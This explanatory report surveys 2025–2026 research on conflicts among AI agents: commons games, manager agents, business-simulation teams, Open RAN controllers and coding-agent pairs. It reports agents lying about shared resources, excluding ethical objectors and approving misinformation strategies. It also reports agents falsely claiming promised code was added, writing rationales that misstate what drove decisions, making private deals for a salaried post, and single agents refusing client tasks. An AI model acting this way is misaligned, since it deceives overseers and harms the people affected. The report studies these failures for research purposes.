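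Rehm also gave groups in the harshest version a treasury of 100 units, and the success rate rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. Even a full lake left five agents 7 fish short each round, so the treasury could only postpone the shortage, but 100 units could cover about fourteen rounds, longer than the game lasted. Still, 29 of the 40 groups failed. They overfished about as much as before and had to pass a law before they could spend any of the money.

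An operator that knows the growth rule can enforce a catch limit in software without waiting for its agents to agree on one. Refusing any catch above 10 would keep a full lake full, however much the agents tried to take. In the harshest version, catch limits could save the fish but couldn't feed all five agents.

### Leaders, bosses and kings

A leader can help without the power to enforce anything. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added leaders to a GovSim fishery in which the growth factor varied at random between 1 and 3. A leader proposed a policy and reported on the catches, but every agent still chose its own catch. The instructions gave leaders characters ranging from competitive to altruistic. Some groups kept one leader throughout, while others elected one of four candidates each cycle.

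These are the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents whose instructions encouraged honesty:

| Leader | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Total catch | Equality (1 = equal catches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 118 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, competitive | 1.1 | 101 | 0.78 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 3.2 | 165 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 5.2 | 182 | 0.90 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 5.8 | 221 | 0.97 |
| Elected, average | 4.5 | 179 | 0.79 |

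Across the three models tested, groups with elections survived 128.6 per cent longer than groups without leaders and caught 55.4 per cent more fish. They also did better than the average group with a fixed leader, but that average includes groups with competitive leaders, which emptied the lake almost at once. In the table, groups with a fixed prosocial leader did better than groups with elections. Elections therefore seem most useful when the operator doesn't know which agent would lead well, since voters mostly chose prosocial or altruistic candidates.

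The comparison with leaderless groups probably overstates the effect of leadership. Unlike the leaderless groups, the elected groups included candidates instructed to value the group's reward, and these agents took less fish. Some of the improvement may come from their restraint rather than from the policies or the voting.

Power over the resource had the opposite effect in Borah's experiments, which adapt a 2011 study of people by Cox, Ostrom and Walker. Three agents choose how much to take, and a fourth sees their choices before taking its own share. In one version the fourth agent is a "boss", limited to $30 a round like the others. In another it is a "king", which can take everything that remains. In the last version, the king also announces the size of the pool and can lie about it. The table gives the percentage of runs that lasted twelve rounds, with five runs for each figure.

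| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the eleven models Borah tested, the survival rate fell by 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king and 87.3 per cent with a king who could lie. Removing the limit on what the king could take lowered survival more than letting the king lie. Even GPT-4o's kings, which took little for most of the game, took a large share in the final round, when there were no later rounds to affect. The simplest precaution for an operator is to cap what any single agent can draw, including the one it trusts to act last.

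Most of the models in these studies were small or already old by October 2026, so the strongest current models may fail less often or in different ways.

### Does it help to describe the agents as friends?

Changing the agents' instructions takes less work than building an electoral system. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, told GovSim agents how they were related but didn't change the game. The instructions described how favourably the agents regarded one another, how much they trusted one another, or how readily they followed one another's proposals. Four models played in groups of three, and the researchers scored each group mainly on how long and how reliably the resource lasted.

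Groups with only friendly relations clearly outscored groups with only hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Friendly descriptions had mixed effects compared with the ordinary game, in which agents were told nothing about their relations. They helped Llama-3.3-70B considerably in some larger groups, barely changed GPT-4.1's score, and produced both gains and losses for the other two models. Telling agents that their relations were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons. An operator would have to test such a description on its own model before relying on it.

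Communication alone also doesn't reliably prevent overuse. Messages greatly reduced overdrawing in the purchasing game. But in Faulkner and colleagues' fishery, the leaderless agents could discuss their catches at length, yet nothing made them hold back afterward, and the GPT-4o groups in the table lasted fewer than two cycles on average.

### When more reasoning helps

Rehm found that turning on extended reasoning in the harshest fishery raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, as much as the treasury did. With reasoning on, the agents proposed and passed more removal laws. Giving one agent the power to enact laws without a vote raised the rate only to 15 per cent, a difference from the baseline that could be due to chance.

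In the energy experiment, more reasoning effort cut the Gemini agents' reserve gap from 0.455 to 0.102, but it made no clear difference for GPT or Grok. Borah also describes an earlier study in which reasoning models took advantage of others' contributions more often and avoided paying to punish those who did.

Part of the explanation may be that reasoning serves whatever goal and powers an agent has. Rehm's agents could turn a good plan into a law that bound everyone, while an agent in the energy experiment could only restrain itself and couldn't talk to the three others or make them do the same. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini improved without any such law.

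Borah's tests of individual skills suggest that when one agent has more power, lack of knowledge isn't the main obstacle to preserving the resource. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 test questions, but groups of GPT-4o-mini agents collapsed within a round or two under a king. All six models scored at least 92 per cent when asked to choose between taking everything now and earning more over time.

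How agents reason about one another also affects how long the resource lasts. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, had five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B play GovSim without talking. When the agents predicted one another's next moves, expecting others to harvest gave them a reason to harvest first. These groups lasted 32 per cent of the twelve rounds on average and collected 207 units. When the agents instead worked out a division of labour from their roles and the shared situation, they lasted 85 per cent of the rounds and collected 400 units. Agents using this second method were given part of the solution, because they were instructed to divide a contested resource into separate shares. Agents that made no predictions and had no such instructions did slightly worse than those that predicted, lasting 26.5 per cent of the rounds.

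### A lasting pool can be an unequal one

Faulkner and colleagues also ran groups of twenty GPT-4.1 agents. When the candidates for leader included one of each character, 90 per cent of groups survived all six cycles. The competitive candidates took an average of 6.55 units per cycle, and the altruistic ones took 0.31. Groups without a leader shared more equally, with an equality score of 0.85 compared with 0.61, but they always emptied the lake in the first cycle.

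However, groups could survive without high inequality. With a fixed prosocial leader, every group of twenty lasted to the end, with a slightly higher total catch and an equality score of 0.95.

Rehm's two most successful remedies differ in the same way, although their success rates are identical. The success measure counts starvation, but not deliberate removal, as a failure. All eleven groups that succeeded through extended reasoning did so by removing members, while ten of the eleven that succeeded with a treasury kept all five. If the five agents had been an operator's own programs, extended reasoning would have left the operator with a healthy resource but at least one job not being done.

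## What changes when a manager agent assigns the roles or makes the final allocation?

The kings in Borah's experiments took from the pool for themselves. A manager agent can instead have no share and only divide a resource among other agents or assign their work. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models divide a company's capital when their advisers disagree.

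### An executive with four advisers

In their benchmark, CEO-Bench, a language model plays the chief executive of an invented company with three to five business units. In each of 13 scenarios, it decides how much capital to move, which units lose it and which units get it. Four advisers press for different things:

| Adviser | Priority | Opposes a plan that would |
|---|---|---|
| Finance chief | Protecting cash and limiting losses | Leave too little cash or too much debt |
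| Technology chief | Building technical capability | Give a unit more money than it can absorb |
| Operations chief | Keeping services running | Make a customer service fragile |
| Marketing chief | Catching demand while it lasts | Miss a critical period of demand |

Each adviser also has private information. The finance chief may have information that borrowing has become harder, while the marketing chief may have information that demand for a product will soon fade. Their disagreements therefore reflect different beliefs as well as different goals. The executive can combine the facts from all four reports, but it must still decide how much growth to give up for a safer cash position.

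In CEO-Bench, the advisers' instructions describe their objections as veto conditions, but the executive can override them. The advisers aren't separate agents, because one model produces their views and the final decision in a single pass. No adviser can argue again after being overruled. CEO-Bench therefore tests how a model weighs written objections, which is easier than dealing with agents that can keep arguing.

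A fixed program scores each plan on four equally weighted measures. Role integration checks whether the plan addresses the advisers' concerns. Conditional boldness compares the size of the shift with the range the designers considered suitable for the company's condition. History-sensitive judgment penalises habits such as repeatedly funding a unit that is already overloaded. Plan validity checks whether the plan meets the hard limits in the executive's prompt, such as a minimum share for each unit.

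An executive could ignore every limit its advisers raise and lose only 10 of the 100 total points on that measure, which makes up 40 per cent of the role-integration score. Another 7.5 points depend on whether its written rationale acknowledges the tensions and explains its priorities.

### Valid plans and cautious ones

The five models produced 65 plans, of which 60 stayed within the hard limits. The most common fault was moving too little capital, which occurred in 21 plans, while 13 plans moved capital to the wrong units.

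What counts as shifting too little depends on the designers' view of the right amount, and their formula penalizes shifting too little more heavily than shifting too much. Dai and colleagues justify this preference for large shifts partly with a McKinsey analysis of 1,600 firms, in which those that moved more than half of their capital spending between units over a decade created more value. That association doesn't show that moving the money caused the success, or that a large shift is right in any one round.

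The ranking of the models is uncertain. Gemma-4-27B has the highest published average, 73.9, ahead of GPT-OSS-20B with 71.9. But the published scores for the 13 scenarios average 74.3 for GPT-OSS-20B and 73.5 for Gemma-4-27B. Each model ran only once per scenario, and most were small or old.

Dai and colleagues also report that models engaging more deeply with conflicting advice act less decisively. Their scores across models don't support this. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma had the two highest scores for both role integration and boldness, and Nemotron-9B had the lowest for both.

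### What the executive did with objections

In one of two worked cases, a company wants to expand a platform unit in a fast-growing market but has only about eight months of cash. The finance chief warns that a large shift could breach the terms of its loans. The technology chief supports the expansion but thinks the unit can absorb only 6 percentage points more capital until it has better infrastructure. The marketing chief wants to move 20 to 25 per cent at once.

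In the other case, earlier rounds had built up a growth unit, and then its market shrank by 35 per cent. The operations chief warns that cutting the unit's funding quickly would disrupt teams that have just expanded.

| Model | Platform case: capital moved | Score | Shrinking market: capital moved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 85 | 15% | 79 |
| Gemma-4-27B | 14% | 82 | 11% | 71 |
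| Qwen-Plus | 7% | 68 | 22% | 88 |
| Nemotron-9B | 6% | 61 | 19% | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 54 | 3% | 35 |

In the platform case, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the marketing chief almost completely, which Dai and colleagues call single-advisor capture. They criticise Haiku's plan for exceeding the technology chief's limit, but Gemma's 14 per cent would also exceed it if, as Gemma's rationale suggests, all of that share went to the platform unit.

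When the market shrank, GPT-OSS-20B accepted the operations chief's objection and spread the cut over two rounds. Qwen-Plus made a deeper cut immediately and scored higher. So accommodating an objection isn't always the better decision, at least by this benchmark's standard.

Some models acting as the executive included every adviser's concern in their rationale, but those concerns didn't affect the allocation. An operator who read only the rationale would think they all had.

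Allocation is difficult even without conflicting advice. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), language models managed a simulated firm's resources as its finance chief, and the firm survived to the end in only 16 per cent of trials. Two experienced finance professionals kept it going every time and earned nearly twice the score of the best model.

### Teams with better business results and worse ethics

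A manager can also affect a trade-off by deciding how to split the work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with AI organisations on 12 tasks. An AI organisation is a group of language-model agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results are for its model Claude Opus 4.1.

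Ten of the tasks were consultancy projects, in which managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and a communications director wrote the proposal for the client. Each of these projects drew on a real case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company or other organisation. The other two tasks were software projects, in which a project manager split the work among coding agents that approved one another's code.

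Language models graded the consultancy proposals for business value and for ethics. The ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the constitution, the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The researchers evaluated the software by running the finished programs and measuring the results.

On average, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. In the consultancy projects, the single agents led by 2.92 points on a seven-point ethics scale. The single agents also refused more often, and refusals received very high ethics scores, but this explained only about 22 per cent of the gap. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points. Crowdworkers who rated 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them also rated the single agents higher on ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0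 to 1, though only one person rated each proposal.

In one project, a bank wanted to earn more from lending and pointed out that poorer and minority customers brought in the most revenue through fees and refinancing. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer loans. Its proposal scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation of agents proposed finding customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000. When some of its agents raised ethical concerns, the organisation added a plan to document the business reasons for the policy in case regulators asked. Its proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

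### The intensive-care task

One of the software projects was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A quarter of the patients had it, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. If discharging a patient costs 1 unit, the possible policies for 100 patients include these:

| Policy | Cost | Sepsis cases missed |
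|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 800 | 0 |
| Treat exactly the 25 patients with sepsis | 275 | 0 |
| Treat 20 of the 25 and nobody else | 240 | 5 |
| Discharge everyone | 100 | 25 |

Better prediction can lower the cost from 800 towards 275 without missing anyone. Below 275, each further saving of 7 units leaves another patient with sepsis untreated. No real program predicts perfectly, so the conflict starts above 275.

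The organisations wrote most of the cheapest programs, which also missed the most sepsis cases. Single agents put more weight on catching sepsis. In 24 of 50 runs, they simply had a language model judge each patient without worked examples, whereas the organisations tried a wider range of methods.

With the later Claude Opus 4.5, single agents used the simple method in 45 of 50 runs, which defaulted to treating everyone. Treating everyone gets a perfect ethics score but goes far over budget. A single agent that does this is ignoring the cost, not finding a better balance between cost and missed cases. Some of the ethics gap may therefore exist because the organisations attempted a trade-off that the single agents avoided.

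### Dropped constraints and excluded objectors

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and identified two likely causes of the gap. One is that when a manager splits a task, each agent works on a small part and tends to overlook constraints that nobody wrote into that part. In the consultancies, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that made financial projections or searched the web contributed to the same proposals without considering those concerns.

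The effect was extreme in one run of the other software project, which was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles. Under the brief, the program had to get as many views as possible with less than 5 per cent misinformation. A single agent's program lowered the rank of articles that looked false, but 20 per cent of its recommendations were still misinformation. The organisation's program raised the rank of such articles, and 88 per cent of its recommendations were misinformation. Its documentation still listed reducing misinformation as a goal. Different agents had written the documentation and the ranking code, and neither could see the other's work.

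*Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem that involved no ethical conflict. In a simulated year at a software company with a boss, managers and workers, the language models could produce plausible task lists but had more trouble preserving the original purpose as plans passed down the hierarchy.

The other likely cause was how agents treated those that objected. In the consultancies, agents busy with their own subtasks ignored emails about ethical concerns, then left the objectors off later emails. They also stopped writing to agents that refused to take part. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore heard mainly from agents that had gone along with the project.

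In the software teams, some disagreements never came up. One coding agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced program, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the difference. Approval can hide a disagreement, as a public answer can when it differs from a private one.

Both explanations are plausible, but they come from reading transcripts. An experiment that kept objectors on the email list would show how much excluding them matters.

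### Whether the manager is to blame

Removing the manager may not help much. Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and the hierarchies scored only slightly lower on both business and ethics. However, every consultancy had a communications director, so a single agent controlled the final text even in the flat ones.

All the agents in the main experiments shared a goal by design, so the gap doesn't show how a manager would handle agents with opposing goals. The closest test was a variation in which some agents had instructions to ignore ethics. Consultancies that mixed these agents with ordinary ones were never Pareto-efficient on business and ethics, but some consultancies with only one kind of agent were.

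The gap also depends on the model. These are the ethics gaps between single agents and organisations, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Intensive care | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the first two settings, the organisations' business advantage nearly vanished as well, falling from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancies. Organisations of Opus 4.5 agents therefore mostly stopped differing from single agents in both business results and ethics. On news recommendations, Opus 4.5 was more cautious both alone and in a team, so the gap didn't change.

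Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, but the GPT models showed little or none. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so their organisations were less effective than a single agent.

### Letting agents choose their own roles

If splitting a task loses information, agents might do better by dividing the work themselves. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared four arrangements. In a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents, a language-model judge scored the quality of their work from 0.25 to 1:

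| Arrangement | How the agents get their roles | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns the roles, and the others work at the same time | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Agents work in a fixed order, see the finished work of those before them, and choose a role or sit out | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Agents announce the roles they intend to take, then all decide at once | 0.510 |
| Shared | Agents all decide at once, with a record of roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

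In a larger test with 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, the sequential arrangement scored 0.875, which was 14 per cent higher than the coordinator's 0.767. The difference was about 12 per cent with two other models.

These results don't show that all hierarchy is worse. The arrangement with the most freedom did worst, well below the coordinator. In the sequential arrangement, agents choose their roles and also see the finished work of those before them, which the coordinator's agents can't do because they work at the same time. A manager that assigned roles one by one as results came in might do just as well, but Dochkina didn't test one. Seeing finished work might also have helped the news team, whose documentation and ranking code contradicted each other.

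The effect of letting agents choose their own roles also depended on the model. In a separate test, choosing roles raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5 per cent compared with fixed roles, but lowered the score of GLM-5, a weaker model, by nearly 10 per cent.

The main limitation for conflicting goals is that the 14 per cent advantage comes from complex projects in which nobody's interests conflict. Some of Dochkina's other tasks did include conflicts, such as a chief executive, lawyers and a finance chief disagreeing about resources, but the sequential Sonnet 4.6 agents scored only 0.594 on them. The pilot also included such tasks, but its published scores average them with the easier ones, so they don't show which arrangement handles conflict better.

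In other experiments, teams did better with more structure. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), coding teams with preassigned work had a median speed 1.36 times that of one agent working alone, compared with 0.88 times for teams that divided the work themselves.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that self-organising teams performed up to 41.1 per cent worse than their best member on machine-learning problems. The teams tended to average the views of experts and non-experts, even after being told who the expert was. A manager could settle this conflict of beliefs by letting the expert decide, but it would have to avoid averaging the views itself.

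### Managers that can punish or refuse

Some managers can also change what the other agents gain from their choices. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used a public-goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Grok agents cooperated 16 per cent of the time on their own and 100 per cent once a manager could punish them. The agents presumably would have stopped contributing if the threat of punishment had been removed, so the threat contained the conflict but did not resolve it.

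Once the manager's post came with a salary, every model except GPT-4o began making private deals to win or keep it. A salary gives the manager a sub-objective of its own, which can compete with treating the other agents fairly.

A manager that can refuse requests may still approve most of them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by Claudius, an agent based on Claude. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because it gave customers discounts and free items too readily. For the second phase, Anthropic added a chief-executive agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions.

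Discounts fell by about 80 per cent under Seymour, the new manager agent, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the entire sale, so the fall in discounts alone overstated the improvement.

Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. For example, neither noticed that a proposed contract to buy onions at a fixed future price would break US law. To Vima reported that in a separate trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, the chief executive accepted a forged board decision suspending its authority.

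Procedures helped more than the manager did. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Adding a separate agent to design and sell branded clothing also worked well, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division between its job and Claudius's. But Project Vend wasn't a controlled experiment. Anthropic also upgraded the model and its tools, and staff grew tired of pressing for discounts, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

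### When a manager resolves a trade-off

None of these experiments shows a manager resolving a trade-off, because none tested whether the agents that lost would now choose the outcome themselves. A manager can more realistically contain a conflict by applying an exchange rate between the goals, which the operator must provide.

In the intensive-care task, suppose that the operator treats a missed sepsis case as equivalent to a cost of *W* units. Treating a patient costs 8. Discharging a patient who has a probability *p* of sepsis costs 1 + *pW* on average. Treatment is therefore the better choice when

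*p* > 7/*W*.

If a missed case counts as 70 units, the program should treat anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of sepsis. If it counts as 14, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. When a manager tells one agent to cut costs and another to detect sepsis, but gives neither the weight of a missed case, *W*, whichever agent writes the final code sets the threshold.

The manager is choosing which concern to hear, rather than weighing them all, if it picks one adviser to follow or if the objections never reach the agent that makes the decision. An operator can check for this by deleting one adviser's report and running the decision again. If the allocation stays the same over several runs, the report probably affected only the explanation. The allocation might also stay the same because the concern was rightly outweighed, so the operator should also test a more serious version of it. If the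 finance chief warns that the company will run out of cash next week and the plan still doesn't change, the executive isn't weighing the warning.

Agents seem to follow explicit limits more reliably than advice. Nearly all the plans in CEO-Bench stayed within the limits in the executive's own prompt, and Project Vend's required checks were among its most effective changes. But the news team had a written limit on misinformation and still lost it when the work was split. An operator needs to repeat such a limit in every relevant subtask and test the finished program against it.

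## How are conflicts handled in mobile networks and shared codebases?

In an Open RAN network, xApps send their requests to the base stations through one controller, so an operator can add software that blocks or changes a request before it takes effect. Coding agents often work on separate copies of a codebase, so their conflicts may not appear until somebody combines the copies.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

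The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the technical specifications for Open RAN, distinguishes three types of conflict between xApps.

In a direct conflict, two xApps request incompatible changes to the same setting, as the energy and call-quality xApps did with transmitter power. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) gives another example, where one xApp assigns a phone to a cell and a second xApp immediately assigns it to a different one. Only the later request has an effect. If the first xApp learns from results, it learns from one it didn't cause.

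In an indirect conflict, two xApps change different settings that affect the same thing. For example, one xApp tilts an antenna while another changes a cell's offset, a number that makes phones more or less likely to switch to that cell. Both changes move the boundary where phones switch cells, so the boundary can swing back and forth as the xApps react to each other.

In an implicit conflict, xApps with different goals and settings interfere in a way nobody had mapped. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) describes an energy xApp that switches off radio units while another xApp tries to secure capacity for data-heavy services. Neither changes the other's settings, but a unit that is off can't carry the extra data.

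Whether a conflict counts as indirect or implicit depends partly on what the operator knows. Wadud and colleagues note that once an operator has discovered an implicit conflict and recorded the link, it can treat the conflict as indirect. They also criticise earlier studies for using "implicit" for conflicts that the O-RAN Alliance calls indirect.

### Detecting a conflict before or after it does harm

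Adamczyk and Kliks designed a detector that stores each request with the setting it changes, the phone or cell it applies to, and how long the change should last. When a new request arrives, the detector compares it with the ones still in effect. If two requests change the same setting for the same cell, they conflict directly. To catch indirect conflicts, the detector also uses a list of settings that affect the same part of the network, so a new antenna tilt would match a recent change to the offset. The detector runs both checks before the new request reaches a base station.

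The detector can't identify an implicit conflict in advance, because the list doesn't contain the link. After a performance measure drops, the detector looks for recent changes that coincide with the drop and adds one to a counter for each. Once a counter passes a threshold, it reports the xApps involved. The same harm therefore has to occur several times before the detector reports a conflict, and a coincidence in time is weak evidence that an xApp caused the harm.

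The detector that Wadud and colleagues built always identifies the type of conflict after performance has dropped. It took about half a millisecond and classified every conflict correctly. But they tested it on an invented model of five xApps and had defined the links between settings and performance themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on a real network.

An operator can also look for conflicts before it installs an xApp. Almohammedi and colleagues describe PACIFISTA, a system that runs applications in a closed test environment, measures how severely they conflict, and blocks combinations that exceed a threshold. Cinemre and colleagues explain that the hard part is building a detailed profile of each application under many conditions and alongside many other applications.

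### Priorities and schedules

The simplest way to resolve a detected conflict is to give one xApp priority over the other. Adamczyk and Kliks simulated 19 base stations and 380 users, with one xApp that tuned handovers (the passing of a phone from one station to another) and one that balanced the load between stations. When the handover xApp had priority, handovers fell by over 7 per cent, but more calls were blocked because busy stations couldn't shed users. When the load xApp had priority, blocked calls fell by over 7 per cent, but handovers and lost connections increased.

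A scheduler instead decides which xApps run at any given time. Cinemre and colleagues tested such a scheduler in a simulation with four radio units, 16 users and two xApps. One xApp set transmission power, and the other assigned blocks of radio frequency to users. Running both without coordination reduced performance by 5 per cent when traffic was light and users moved slowly, and by 16 per cent when traffic was heavy and users moved fast.

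These two xApps had the same goal, to transmit as much data as possible. They conflicted because the researchers had trained each one alone, with the resource it didn't control divided equally. When both ran together, the power xApp could send power to a frequency block that wasn't assigned to any user. This is closer to a conflict of beliefs than of goals, since each xApp had learned to operate in a network without the other.

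The scheduler used reinforcement learning to choose which xApps to run each second, based on the users' average speed and the amount of data arriving. If it switched an xApp off, that xApp's last settings stayed in place. It did better than running both xApps without coordination, but worse than running just one of them. It could presumably have matched that result by always choosing the same xApp, so training probably hadn't produced the best schedule.

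Cinemre and colleagues then added two simple programs that divided power or frequency equally, as fallbacks for the scheduler. The scheduler had not improved results without them. Now it picked one program for each resource, and this version transmitted more data than any other arrangement.

### Quality thresholds and compromise

QACM, the method that chose the compromise setting in the energy-saving simulation, uses a minimum acceptable level for each performance measure. It predicts performance at the possible settings and picks one where every measure meets its minimum, or comes as close as possible. QACM adapts Nash bargaining by adding these minimums.

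Wadud and colleagues ran that simulation 500 times with each of five rules. The compromise delivered 90 to 100 per cent more data per joule than giving priority to either xApp. It also reduced handovers by 2.2 per cent compared with letting the latest request stand. Resetting the power to its default of 30 dBm caused the most lost connections, although 30 is between the two requested values, 3 and 50.

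QACM needs reliable predictions, which are hard to get when network conditions change quickly. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) addresses this with software that takes the size of past prediction errors into account when making decisions. The software protects a minimum signal strength of −95 dBm (numbers closer to zero are stronger). In 95 per cent of past cases, its predictions were wrong by no more than 3.36 dB.

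Suppose a coverage xApp asks for 1 dB more power and the energy xApp asks for 1 dB less. The requests cancel out, so the software predicts no change in the signal and decides as follows:

| Weakest signal now | Decision |
|---|---|
| −91.64 dBm or stronger | Allow both requests, because even a prediction error of 3.36 dB would leave the signal strong enough |
| Between −98.36 and −91.64 dBm | Hold back the energy xApp's cut and check again in half a second |
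| Weaker than −98.36 dBm | Reduce or block the cut |

After two delays, the software stops waiting and calculates how much of the cut is safe. For example, if the signal is −92.5 dBm, adding the coverage xApp's 1 dB increase and subtracting the possible error of 3.36 dB gives −94.86 dBm. This is 0.14 dB above the minimum, so the energy xApp gets 14 per cent of the cut it requested.

In a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 users, the method did better than the alternatives on all three measures:

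| Rule | Data rate (Mbit/s) | Energy used (joules) | Decisions with the signal below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every request | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Priority for the coverage xApp | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Tolerate, delay or reduce | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

The signal was still below the minimum in more than half of the decisions. The method's statistical guarantee applies only to conflicts the software tolerates, and none of those led to a weak signal. Wadud and colleagues don't explain in detail why allowing some power cuts produced fewer weak signals than blocking them all.

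The paper reports 30 per cent fewer interventions than under fixed priority, based on one run in which the software reduced or blocked 280 of 400 cuts. The software delayed another 101. If delays count as interventions, as they do in the paper's own comparison, the improvement falls to less than 5 per cent. That seems the fairer count for the energy xApp, which got its full request without delay in only 19 of the 400 conflicts.

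### Training xApps together or merging them

Engineers can try to prevent conflicts by training xApps together, so that each accounts for the others' intended actions. Cinemre and colleagues note that this may be impossible when the xApps come from different firms. Another method, distillation, trains a single controller on what several existing xApps have learned. It needs a lot of data from varied conditions, and engineers may have to repeat it when the network changes.

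A single controller can't issue two opposing requests, but its trade-off between energy use and call quality is inside a trained neural network, so an operator would probably find it harder to inspect or adjust than a written threshold.

### From simulation to real networks

All the Open RAN results above come from simulations. The 2026 study of delayed power cuts is one of the more realistic, because each decision changed the simulated network for later decisions.

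Researchers have begun testing on physical equipment. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Sultana and colleagues put xApps' control messages in order on a software-defined radio test bed, which uses programmable radio hardware. None of these studies reports a result from a live commercial network, so the size of the gains there is unknown.

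### Pairs of coding agents

Two features can often coexist in one codebase if somebody designs the code for both, whereas two requests for different power levels can't both be fully met. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether pairs of agents could build compatible features on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had its own feature to add and its own copy of the code, and the two could message each other at any time. The researchers had already confirmed that the features could work together. After the agents finished, they merged the copies and ran the tests for both features.

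According to the paper's summary, the pairs' success rate was 30 per cent lower than that of one agent building both features, but the gap is larger in its detailed counts. Across five models, single agents completed 1,039 tasks and pairs completed 558, or 46 per cent fewer. GPT-5 fell from 315 tasks to 183, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 307 to 168. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

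Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two copies of the code change the same lines and the merging software can't combine them. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had merge conflicts in 29.4 per cent of cases, compared with 51.5 per cent for those that didn't. But messages didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use, so the copies merged cleanly but the merged code failed.

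Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts closely. In 42 per cent, an agent had explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't have noticed before the merge, because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code.

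### Requests that collide

The models in *CooperBench* were old by late 2026, but a newer one had similar trouble. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents requests from two developers who might not know about each other. In "contradictory" tasks, both requests change the same code in incompatible ways. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and the other wants the option to sort it in descending order. Each agent may replace the same line with a version that serves only its own developer, although one line could do both. In "complementary" tasks, the two pieces of code must exchange data in a format both can use.

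| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks solved | Complementary tasks solved | Cost of contradictory tasks (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents in turn | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| In parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| In parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| In parallel, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

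Three smaller open models, each tested in two coding tools, showed the same large drop when agents worked in parallel.

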